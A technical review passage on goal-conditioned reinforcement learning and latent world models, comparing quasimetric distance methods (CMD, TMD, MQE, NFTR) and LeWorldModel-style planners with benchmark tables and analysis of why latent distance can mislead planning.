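The successor distance still obeys the triangle inequality. In *NFTR*, Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue this by considering a robot that starts at $s$, follows the best policy for reaching $w$, and then switches to the best policy for reaching $g$. The discounts for the two legs multiply, and the best policy for going from $s$ to $g$ does at least as well as this route. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum.

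Myers and colleagues estimate the distance from temporal contrastive learning, which scores a pair $(s,g)$ by how much more likely $g$ is to follow $s$ than to appear in the data overall. Subtracting the log-score of $(s,g)$ from that of $(g,g)$ cancels the overall frequency of $g$ and leaves the successor distance. Their method, Contrastive Metric Distillation (CMD), trains an MRN to represent this difference.

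On AntMaze, a benchmark in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, CMD reached 68.0% and 74.5% of goals on two sets of recordings from the largest maze. QRL reached 52.9% and 51.5%, and contrastive learning without a quasimetric reached 48.6% and 54.1%. Myers and colleagues used only small networks in this comparison.

### Stitching

*Stitching* means joining parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. Suppose one recording goes from A to B in 5 steps and another goes from B to C in 7. Contrastive training never treats A and C as a true pair, so it tends to push them apart. A quasimetric network that has learned the two shorter distances can't make $d(A,C)$ greater than 12. Plan2Vec found such routes by searching a graph during training, but a quasimetric network's architecture enforces the limit without a search.

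The limit helps only if the encoder maps B to nearly the same point in both recordings. It also stops $d(A,C)$ only from being too large, not from being too small.

Myers and colleagues tested stitching with one-way recordings in a two-dimensional space, where many journeys required combining parts of several recordings. CMD reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

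### From recorded behaviour to better routes

Contrastive learning has a limitation that the definition of $d_{\text{SD}}$ hides. It estimates how the *recorded* policy travels, whereas the definition takes the best policy. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, add two constraints to close this gap. Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), also measures distances from a state-action pair $(s,a)$, meaning a state in which the agent has already chosen action $a$:

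- Choosing an action costs nothing, so $d(s,(s,a))=0$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $s$ to a goal can then be no greater than the distance after the best action.
- The distance after an action must agree with the average over its possible results: $e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$. A lucky result therefore counts only as often as it happens.

Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly enforcing these constraints and the triangle inequality leads to the optimal distance if the data cover every state and action. The trained version adds the constraints as penalties with a weight set by hand, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

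On OGBench, the benchmark for reaching goals using recorded data, TMD's advantage was clearest where stitching or randomness mattered. When trained on short recordings of an ant robot in a large maze, TMD reached 37.3% of goals, compared with 29.0% for CMD and 18.4% for QRL. When trained on recordings of aimless exploration in a maze with random teleporters, it reached 49.6%, compared with 0.2% for CMD and 2.3% for QRL.

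TMD can handle randomness in theory, but it didn't always perform best. In the teleporter maze, it reached 29.3% of goals with a point robot, while a simpler method without a quasimetric reached 44.4%. One TMD result may also be hard to reproduce. For an ant robot given images of the same maze, the original paper reports 38.5%, while Bao and colleagues report 0.9%.

TMD's second constraint passes information back one step at a time, which is slow when a goal is thousands of steps away. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare the present state with one $k$ steps later in the same recording:

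$$e^{-d((s_t,a_t),g)}\;\leftarrow\;\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(s_{t+k},g)} .$$

Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE) draws the jump length $k$ at random and sometimes sets it to 1. Longer jumps speed up learning, but with them MQE takes the recorded route between the two states as given. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than TMD's, promising only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded one when the set of states is finite and coverage is full. For a humanoid robot in a giant maze, MQE reached 26.5% of goals with random jump lengths and none with single steps alone.

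The table compares percentage success rates on OGBench. HIQL, which doesn't use a quasimetric, trains one policy to propose subgoals and another to reach them. "Short" means short recordings.

| Task | MQE | TMD | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze, short | 59.2 | 9.1 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Ant robot, giant maze, short | 35.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short | 26.5 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
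| Ant robot from images, giant maze, short | 26.9 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Two cubes from images, noisy recordings | 25.9 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 59.4 |
| Button puzzle from images | 17.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| Average of all 19 datasets | 36.3 | 13.0 | 9.8 | 18.7 |

MQE's lead comes mostly from long mazes, and HIQL did much better on several image-based object manipulation tasks. The averages for the weaker baselines may be unreliable because QRL, CMD and contrastive learning have identical scores and error margins on three unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying mistake.

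Zheng and colleagues also tested MQE on a real WidowX robot arm, which received its goal as a photograph. The training recordings showed single actions, such as putting one object on a plate, while the harder tests required several in a row. The figures are successes out of 15 attempts. GCBC imitates the recordings, GCIQL learns an ordinary value function, and TRA combines imitation with contrastive learning:

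| Task | MQE | GCBC | GCIQL | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These results are good evidence that MQE can stitch skills on a real robot, though not reliably beyond two objects. They don't isolate the effect of the triangle inequality, because none of the other methods used a quasimetric.

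### Using the inequality without trusting the distance

Exact distances are hard to learn, and a system may not need them. Bao and colleagues keep HIQL's subgoals and use a quasimetric only to decide which recorded subgoals the policy should imitate. For a subgoal $w$, they compute the *triangle slack*,

$$\Delta(s,w,g)=d(s,w)+d(w,g)-d(s,g),$$

and multiply the subgoal's training weight by $e^{-\kappa\Delta}$. If the direct distance is 7, a subgoal with legs of 3 and 4 has no slack and keeps its full weight. One with legs of 6 and 5 has a slack of 4, and with $\kappa=1$ it keeps only 1.8%. The architecture guarantees that slack is never negative, so even a badly trained distance can't increase a subgoal's weight.

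Slack can also penalise a subgoal because reaching it depends on chance. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms, with no way back, and both rooms lead to the goal equally quickly. Either room is on an optimal route, but insisting on one of them halves the chance of success. Under the successor distance, that room's slack is $\log 2\approx0.69$. This example contradicts the claim in the paper's proof that positive slack means a subgoal is off the optimal route. The penalty is still sensible because the robot can't count on reaching that room.

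NFTR also replaces HIQL's Gaussian distribution over subgoals with a *normalizing flow*, a network that can represent a distribution with several separate peaks. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can average two routes and put the subgoal inside the wall between them.

In tests on five maze tasks, the flow alone raised the success rate by 8.9 to 37.1 percentage points. Adding the trained distance and the slack penalty raised it by another 0.8 to 5.0 points. On two of the five tasks, the chosen setting was $\kappa=0$, so slack had no effect. Replacing the trained distance network with a frozen one with random weights changed the success rate by at most 4 points on every task.

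The best evidence for slack comes from a single-cube task, where success rose from 22.2% at $\kappa=0$ to 47.1% at $\kappa=2$. The inequality can therefore help as a prior on some tasks, but most of NFTR's improvement in mazes does not come from the inequality.

### Policies in place of search

QRL, CMD, TMD and MQE assume that directed temporal distance is the right geometry for reaching goals. They train a policy to choose actions that reduce this distance, usually with a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. At run time the policy acts without comparing alternative plans. Their success rates therefore measure the distance and the policy together, and don't show whether a planner could use the distance.

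Wang and colleagues tested a sampling planner similar to CEM with QRL's learned values in simulated mazes with varying goals. The planner scored 60.7 and their policy scored 162.9, on a scale where a handwritten controller scores 100.

Results on OGBench favor a symmetric distance for long mazes. ALPS, the Laplacian planner of Shehmar and colleagues, searches a graph built from such a distance. When trained on short recordings from the giant maze, it reached more than twice as many goals as MQE with both the ant and the humanoid. Those mazes have no one-way passages, so MQE's directed distance has little advantage there. On the task with two cubes, MQE succeeded 40.8% of the time, while ALPS almost always failed.

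A learned quasimetric could also guide a graph search. If it never overestimates the length of a single step, the triangle inequality ensures that it never overestimates the length of a whole route. A\* search is guaranteed to find the shortest route when its estimates have this property. Wang and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it.

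## LeWorldModel: planning toward a goal image by latent distance

LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes and colleagues released in March 2026, learns to encode images and to predict the next encoding. It plans using the straight-line distance between the predicted final encoding and the goal's encoding. Quasimetric methods instead train a network to estimate how far apart two states are.

### Two loss terms

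LeWM learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. Its encoder, a small vision transformer, turns each image into a latent state of 192 numbers. The forward model, a second transformer, takes recent latent states and an action and predicts the next latent state. LeWM keeps only every fifth image, so each prediction covers five time steps and uses a block of five motor commands as its action.

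The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\|f(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is a batch of latent states and $\lambda=0.1$. The prediction term alone would allow collapse. SIGReg, the Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularizer, prevents it by pushing the latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

Testing whether 192-dimensional data are Gaussian is hard, so SIGReg runs many one-dimensional tests:

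1. It draws 1,024 random directions $u$, each a vector of length 1.
2. It projects every latent state onto each direction, $h_n=u\cdot z_n$, which turns the batch into a list of single numbers.
3. It compares each list with a standard bell curve using the Epps–Pulley test:
$$T=\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e^{ith_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt .$$
4. It averages $T$ over the directions.

The sum is the *characteristic function* of the projected numbers, which determines their distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its value for a standard Gaussian. The function $w$ weights each $t$. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections are standard Gaussian in every direction, so is the full distribution.

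If the encoder collapses and returns zero for every image, every $h_n$ is 0 and the sum equals 1 for all $t$. The Gaussian value is 0.61 at $t=1$ and 0.14 at $t=2$, so every direction fails the test. An encoder that puts all its states on one line also fails, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the line, so the projections onto them cluster near zero.

### From a goal photograph to motor commands

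LeWM encodes the current image and the goal image, then searches for actions with the cross-entropy method (CEM). Each plan has five blocks of five actions, so if each action is two numbers, a plan is 50 numbers. In each of up to 30 rounds, the planner rolls out 300 plans and scores each by $\|\hat z_5-z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the plan's predicted final latent state and the goal's. It then refits the mean and spread of each number to the 30 best plans. The robot executes all 25 actions of the final mean plan before planning again from a new image.

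In an example from *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026), the best value for one number in the plan is about 0.7. Refitting might move that number's mean from 0 to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.69 over three rounds, while shrinking its standard deviation from 1 to 0.16. A number that doesn't affect the outcome keeps a standard deviation near 1. Thirty rounds require 45,000 forward-model predictions.

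In the usual test, the goal is an image recorded 25 steps after the start, and the robot has 50 steps to reach it. The goal is therefore just within the planner's horizon, and the robot plans at most twice.

### What the distance has to mean

The planner treats a smaller Euclidean distance to the goal as more progress, but neither loss term enforces this relationship. The prediction term penalizes only errors in the forward model's prediction of the next latent state, and SIGReg constrains only the overall distribution of latent states.

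For example, suppose a model has no prediction error and its two-dimensional latent states follow an exact standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating each state about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin preserves this distribution, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. A new forward model that undoes the rotation, applies the old model and rotates the result also makes no errors. The rotation can therefore change the distances between latent states without changing either loss. Two states in the same direction, 1.0 and 1.1 from the origin, start 0.1 apart. If one turns half a circle more than the other, they end up 2.1 apart.

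Real networks are unlikely to learn anything so contorted, because smooth functions are easier to fit. Maes and colleagues also found that latent trajectories on one task became straighter during training, although no loss term rewards straightness. Useful distances are therefore a by-product of training. Later work documents where they fail and how to repair them.

### Planning on pretrained features

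DINO-WM, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids collapse by using a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images. It trains only a forward model to predict the next features. Like LeWM, it plans with CEM, but it uses about 200 times as many tokens (the vectors a transformer processes) per image, which makes planning much slower.

V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), also uses CEM to plan toward a goal image. It controls real robot arms and uses a frozen encoder pretrained on video. It measures the distance between latent states by summing absolute differences rather than squared ones. The robot executes only the first action before replanning, so it can correct errors sooner than LeWM can.

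### Success rates and costs

Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on four simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. In TwoRoom, it travels through a door. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must match a target configuration. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

On Push-T, LeWM succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for DINO-WM and 78.0% for PLDM, the latent planner from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Like LeWM, PLDM trains its encoder from scratch, but its loss has seven terms. LeWM also did best of the three on Reacher. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWM on the cube task, and both other methods beat LeWM on TwoRoom.

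Boylan and Hokamp retrained LeWM and tested it on more episodes. It succeeded in 93.2% of episodes on Push-T, 85.5% on TwoRoom, 68.8% on Reacher and 66.2% on the cube task. The cube result is less impressive than it looks, because Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) found in *LeWAM* that a robot that doesn't move at all succeeds in 42.7% of such episodes, since the cube often starts close enough to its target.

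Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWM does worse on TwoRoom because only a two-dimensional position varies there, which is hard to spread over a 192-dimensional Gaussian. A linear readout recovers the position from the latent state almost perfectly (correlation 0.996), so the weakness must lie in the forward model, the distances or the planner.

LeWM has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one GPU. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

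In further tests on Push-T, adding a loss for reconstructing images lowered LeWM's success rate from 96.0% to 86.0%. This supports leaving the decoder out, although results varied more between training runs with the reconstruction loss. Removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the forward model during training, lowered success to 78%, a drop as large as the gap between LeWM and PLDM. Replacing CEM with plain gradient descent lowered success to 26%, while Adam, a more sophisticated gradient method, reached 84%.

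### Preventing collapse by predicting actions

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replace SIGReg with an inverse model $g$, which predicts the action from two successive latent states:

$$\mathcal L=\|f(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\|g(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\|^2 .$$

If the encoder collapses, $g$ always receives the same input and can do no better than predict the average action. The error can fall further only if the latent states reflect what the action did. The planner doesn't use $g$.

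As in PcLast, this loss favours encoding what the agent controls. In a toy world with one controllable dot and one that moved at random, the encoder made significant use of only two of its 64 dimensions, enough to encode the controllable dot's position. When the agent controlled a triangle's position but not its random rotation, a decoder trained afterwards drew a blur in the right place.

Ivashkov and colleagues found that action prediction roughly matched SIGReg on three tasks and beat it on the cube task, 84% to 59%. Each model took less than four hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU. However, the team had to tune $\lambda$ for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, and the value that suited TwoRoom caused collapse on Reacher.

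Boylan and Hokamp try to make the method more reliable by turning action prediction into a multiple-choice question. The inverse model must pick out the true action from all $N$ actions in the training batch. A collapsed encoder gives every transition the same list of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, and each action is the right answer exactly once. The average loss is then

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log p_i\;\ge\;\log N,$$

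because the probabilities sum to 1. Collapse therefore never beats random guessing. They compared three ways of preventing collapse, using the same encoder, forward model and planner and one fixed weight for each action loss. The figures are average success rates over three training runs:

| Task | SIGReg | Action regression | Contrastive action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
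| Reacher | 68.8% | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Push-T | 93.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| OGBench Scene | 58.0% | 75.3% | 80.0% |

Action regression collapsed in two of its three Reacher runs. On Push-T, both action losses preserved less information about the block's orientation than SIGReg did. Because the agent turns the block only through contact, many actions carry little information about its orientation.

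In the Scene task, one arm operates a drawer, a window and two buttons and moves a cube. Action regression succeeded in 75.3% of episodes and SIGReg in 58.0%. Random actions succeeded in 52%, because many episodes start close to the goal, so SIGReg's result is hard to distinguish from chance. Boylan and Hokamp suggest that the contrastive version may also benefit from more accurate prediction, since its final prediction error was about 0.002 against 0.004 for SIGReg. This explanation is unlikely, because the contrastive version's latent states were also about four times less spread out, and relative to that spread its squared error was roughly eight times larger than SIGReg's.

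SIGReg and the contrastive version each scored 0 out of 250 on the official Scene benchmark, with one training run per method. The benchmark has five fixed goals and allows 750 steps. The success rates in the table therefore show only that these models can complete the last 25 steps of a task.

Action losses can also discard information the planner needs. On two puzzles with grids of buttons, SIGReg reached 50% and 52%, while the contrastive version reached 34% and 26%. On the smaller puzzle, linear readouts recovered the buttons' states almost perfectly from SIGReg's latent states but not at all from the contrastive version's. A button changes much the same way whichever action presses it, so its state hardly helps identify the action. These results also come from one training run per method.

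Lee, Suh and Lee (2026) point out another weakness of action regression in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*. Suppose the recorded action is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the next latent state reveals its size but not its sign. The best guess is 0 whether or not the size is known, with an average squared error of 2.5, so regression doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the size. A contrastive loss does, because knowing the size rules out half the candidates.

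Their method, CIA, draws its incorrect candidates from a learned model of what the recorded policy might have done in the same situation. They also keep SIGReg and add the action losses to it. Averaged over five tasks and two sampling planners, success was 51.5% for LeWM, 53.9% with action regression, 55.3% with Boylan and Hokamp's loss and 60.8% with CIA. With CEM on Push-T, the two older action losses stayed within a point of LeWM. In Boylan and Hokamp's tests, where those losses replaced SIGReg, they fell 6.5 to 7.7 points behind. Action prediction therefore seems to work better when added to SIGReg than when replacing it.

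### LeWAM: learning which actions to try

CEM starts from random actions, which becomes a problem when a plan has many numbers to choose. In one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, each action has 24 numbers, so a 25-step plan has 600, and random samples will rarely include a successful grasp. Their model, LeWAM (October 2026), keeps LeWM's prediction loss and SIGReg but also learns to propose actions.

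It learns this by *flow matching*. Training mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-s)\epsilon+sA$, for a random $s$ between 0 and 1. A network takes the mixture, recent latent states and the goal as input, and predicts $A-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To propose actions, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in eight small steps. Different noise can lead to different routes. In a test with two doors, its proposals used both, while a network trained to predict the average action mostly used one and sometimes hit the wall.

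LeWAM plans by proposing five actions, predicting the resulting latent state, and repeating from that state until the plan is long enough. It builds several plans this way and improves each with five steps of gradient descent on the latent distance to the goal. The robot executes the first five actions of the best plan and then replans.

Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM averaged a 93.5% success rate, compared with 50.9% for LeWM with CEM. Most of the gain seems to come from the proposals. On four of the tasks, executing the proposals directly succeeded 86.7% of the time, and planning raised this only to 91.5%. LeWAM takes about 19 milliseconds to compute a plan, compared with about 655 for LeWM. It replans five times as often as LeWM does with its standard settings, so its total planning time over 25 steps is about a seventh of LeWM's.

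On a real robot arm, Fu and colleagues tested only the proposals, without planning or a goal image. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, while Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 35.

Fu and colleagues also moved the goal farther along the recorded trajectories:

| Task | LeWM, 25 steps | LeWM, 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 68.7% | 2.7% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
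| Cube | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Scene | 44.7% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 56.0% |
| Button puzzle | 10.0% | 0.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

To reach a distant goal, a planner can either predict farther ahead, which lets errors accumulate, or reduce the latent distance a little at a time, which works only if that distance measures progress along the whole route. Planning at several time scales is one way to shorten the predictions.

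## When distance to the goal misleads the planner

In TwoRoom, a reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* looks for the cause, first in the model's predictions and then in its distances.

The forward model's predictions stay accurate over many steps. The paper compares the model's error on recorded action sequences with the error of assuming that nothing moves. After 25 steps, the planner's maximum horizon, the model's error is 9% of that baseline, and after 75 steps it is 19%.

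The distances do not hold up. The paper encodes images of the agent at many positions and compares latent distance with true distance:

| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units the average barely changes, and beyond about 120 it falls, so moving away from the goal can lower the planner's cost. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

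The paper doesn't explain the plateau, but the plateau's height is about what SIGReg would produce. SIGReg is the regulariser in LeWorldModel's loss, and it pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian. Two independent draws from a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically $\sqrt{2\times192}\approx19.6$ apart. Past 80 units, the planner can therefore tell little more from latent distance than that the two images are different.

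As in the original LeWorldModel, a linear readout still recovers the agent's position almost perfectly, here with an average error of 1.7 units.

### A better ruler that plans worse

The paper keeps the encoder and forward model frozen and replaces only the cost that CEM minimises. One replacement is the distance between positions recovered by the linear readout. The other is a small network's estimate of how many steps separate two latent states. The network is trained on pairs of frames from the same recording to predict the number of frames between them.

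| Cost | Correlation with spatial distance | Goals reached at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.437 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.9897 | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.819 | 98% |

The learned step count works better as a planning cost than decoded position, even though decoded position measures spatial distance almost perfectly. Of the three costs, only the step count is higher for states across the wall from the goal. It correlates less well with spatial distance partly because it includes detours, which the planner must account for.

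The gap between 88% and 98% is only five episodes out of 50, from one trained model. The order reverses on the weights that Maes and colleagues released, where planning with latent distance reaches 14% of the distant goals, with the learned step count 34%, and with position decoded by a simple linear readout 70%. The forward model in those weights is less accurate. The step-count network had been trained on encodings of real frames, and its error rose by 74% on predicted encodings. Training it on predicted encodings as well cut that increase to 11%, and the 34% result includes this correction.

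Across four trained models, a higher rank correlation between latent and true distance always came with higher success at 100 steps. The most accurate model reached 26% of goals and a less accurate one reached 14%, an exception to the paper's claim that success fell as prediction accuracy rose. These results can't establish either pattern because each model was trained only once and the models also differed in their input settings.

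### Exact prediction allows many geometries

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that even a perfect forward model leaves Euclidean distances undetermined. Let $E$ be an encoder and $h$ a forward model that makes no errors, so that $h(E(s),a)=E(s')$ whenever action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$ and define

$$E_A(s)=A\,E(s),\qquad h_A(z,a)=A\,h(A^{-1}z,a).$$

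The new forward model undoes the change of coordinates, applies the old model and changes the coordinates back. It is also exact:

$$h_A(E_A(s),a)=A\,h(E(s),a)=A\,E(s')=E_A(s').$$

Suppose an agent at (0, 0) can move one unit right or one unit up. One goal is at (2, 0) and the other is at (0, 3), so the first is nearer. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of two moves the first goal to (4, 0) and leaves the second at (0, 3). A step to the right now adds (2, 0), so every prediction is still correct and the first goal is still two steps away, but the second goal is now nearer in latent space. A larger stretch can make the ratio of the first distance to the second arbitrarily large. If the goals lie in different directions from the agent but not on separate axes, a linear map can first move them onto separate axes.

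The same arithmetic can mislead CEM. Suppose (0, 0) is the goal and the other two points are the predicted ends of two candidate plans. The stretch reverses which plan has the lower cost.

This theorem covers models trained only to predict. SIGReg would penalise the stretch because it pushes the latent space toward equal variance in every direction. But twisting a Gaussian latent space can also change distances without affecting prediction or SIGReg, so SIGReg doesn't remove the problem. The theorem implies that low prediction error is no evidence that latent distance is a good planning objective, not that latent distance is always a bad one.

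Equal variance across latent directions can also mislead the planner, because the few directions relevant to the task may contribute little to the distance. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, define the *metric leverage* of a latent direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random states, which equals twice the variance in that direction. Suppose that a block's position and angle take up three of 192 directions, that all directions have equal variance, and that the other 189 are independent of the block. A linear readout can recover the block's pose exactly, but the pose accounts for only 3/192, or 1.6%, of the expected squared distance. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared pose distance is then $\sqrt{3/192}=0.125$.

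Hu and colleagues measured how well latent distance tracks task-state distance in trained LeWorldModel encoders. The rank correlations were 0.13 on Push-T, 0.18 on Reacher, 0.00 on the cube task and 0.41 in TwoRoom. DINO-WM, which plans on pretrained image features, had higher correlations on all four, including 0.70 on Push-T. It still planned worse than LeWorldModel on Push-T, where its better distances did not make up for a relative prediction error eight times as large.

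Hu and colleagues fix the encoder with SCALE, a loss that raises the correlation between latent distances and distances in the simulator's true state. When planning with iCEM, a version of CEM that reuses good samples, SCALE raised success rates by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on five tasks. A control that trained the encoder to make the same state easy to read out did worse than SCALE on four of the five. However, SCALE needs the true state during training, and a robot with only a camera doesn't have access to it.

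### Straightening the path through latent space

In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang and colleagues use only the order of the images. If a recorded trajectory becomes a straight line of equal steps in latent space, the distance between two of its states is proportional to the number of steps between them. Their loss compares successive movements $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{curv}}=1-\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}.$$

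The loss is 0 if the trajectory continues straight, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it doubles back. Training adds a multiple of this loss to the usual prediction loss. To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues stop the prediction loss from adjusting the target encoding, so the encoder can't lower the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

Straightening should also make gradient descent on the actions faster. To show why, they analyse a linear model, $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t$, in which the planning cost is a quadratic function of the actions. Gradient descent is slow on a quadratic that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The *condition number* $\kappa$ measures this imbalance as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest non-zero one. If $A$ differs from the identity by at most $\varepsilon<1$, then for a plan of $K$ steps

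$$\kappa\le\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}.$$

For five steps and a perfectly balanced $B$, the limit is about 5 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 6,561 when $\varepsilon=0.5$. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in practice. A small curvature loss implies a small $\varepsilon$ only along directions that appear in the recordings, and only under further assumptions about smooth actions.

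Wang and colleagues tested goals 25 steps away, using gradient descent and executing each plan without replanning. They compared frozen DINOv2 features, the same features passed through a small trained network (a projector), and a projector trained with straightening. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Frozen features | Projector | Projector with straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
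| Wall with a door | 52.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3 | 44.0 | 94.0 |
| Medium maze | 40.8 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Push-T | 56.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 |

Training the projector accounts for most of the improvement on three tasks. Straightening matters most in the U-shaped maze, where the two arms lie close together but the route between them is long. With replanning, the straightened version reached 100% in the first two environments, 98.7% in the medium maze and 85.3% on Push-T.

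For goals 50 steps away, straightening the projector raised success with replanning from 72% to 88% in the medium maze, but success on Push-T fell from 26.7% to 24.0%. Straight trajectories also don't help with one-way moves, because the cost is still a symmetric distance.

### Matching turns to actions

Temporal straightening penalises every bend, including those the agent makes on purpose. If a robot moves east and then north, its latent path ought to turn. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, match the angle between two latent movements to the angle between the actions that caused them:

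$$\mathcal L_{\text{CGS}}=\operatorname*{average}_{t\ne s}\big[\cos(v_t,v_s)-\cos(a_t,a_s)\big]^2 .$$

For the move east and then north, the cosine between the actions is 0. Temporal straightening gives a right-angled latent path a loss of 1, while control-geometry straightening (CGS) gives it a loss of 0. When both actions point the same way, both losses are lowest for a straight path.

In the linear model, when the data cover all directions, CGS favours an $A$ equal to the identity and a $B$ that gives each action direction a separate, equally large effect. The planning cost then curves equally in every direction the actions control, which helps a sampling planner find good actions from fewer candidates.

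Fu and Ning added each loss to LeWorldModel and ran CEM with 128 candidates per round instead of the usual 300. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With temporal straightening | With CGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Cube | 63.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| TwoRoom | 76.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Reacher | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Most differences between the two straightening methods are no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. CGS has a clearer advantage on Push-T with MPPI, a planner that averages all its candidates and gives better-scoring ones more weight. It reached 77.3%, against 64.7% with temporal straightening and 64.0% with neither method.

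Matching actions goes wrong on Reacher because the same torque moves the arm's fingertip in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. Fu and Ning found that the action alone predicted none of the variation in fingertip movement, while the action and the arm's state together predicted 98% of it. On Push-T, the action alone predicted 99.9% of the agent's movement.

CGS also doesn't directly encourage latent distance to account for detours. If each action moves an agent a fixed distance in the chosen direction, a scaled map of the room satisfies the loss perfectly away from the walls. Distances on that map ignore walls, just as distances between decoded positions do. CGS makes good actions easier to find under a given cost, but it doesn't directly make that cost reflect the length of the route.

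### Training distance as a value

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that latent distance estimates travel cost directly. They define the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ as $V(s,g)=-\|E(s)-E(g)\|$ and charge one unit for every step before the goal. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, the error is

$$x=-1+\gamma V(s',g)-V(s,g),$$

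where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The loss is $\tau x^2$ when $x$ is positive and $(1-\tau)x^2$ when it is negative. With $\tau=0.9$, it penalises an estimate that is too pessimistic nine times as heavily as one that is equally too optimistic. The estimates therefore lean towards the best outcomes in the recordings, which helps when the recorded movement is random.

They first trained the encoder on this loss and then trained a forward model on the finished latent states. Their tests used MPPI in an environment with a wall and a door, whose positions changed between episodes, and in mazes with layouts absent from the training data. The figures are success rates in per cent:

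| Encoder training | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a regulariser against collapse | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value, Euclidean distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, quasimetric distance | 71 | 96 | 63 |
| Value (quasimetric) and prediction together | 61 | 85 | 43 |

The quasimetric version did best even though distances in the wall environment are the same in both directions. Destrade and colleagues attribute this to its greater flexibility. Training the encoder on prediction and value together did worse than training it on value alone, so the two losses seem to interfere with each other in the shared latent space. The maze figures come from only 80 trials per method, so the difference between 54% and 49% could easily be due to chance.

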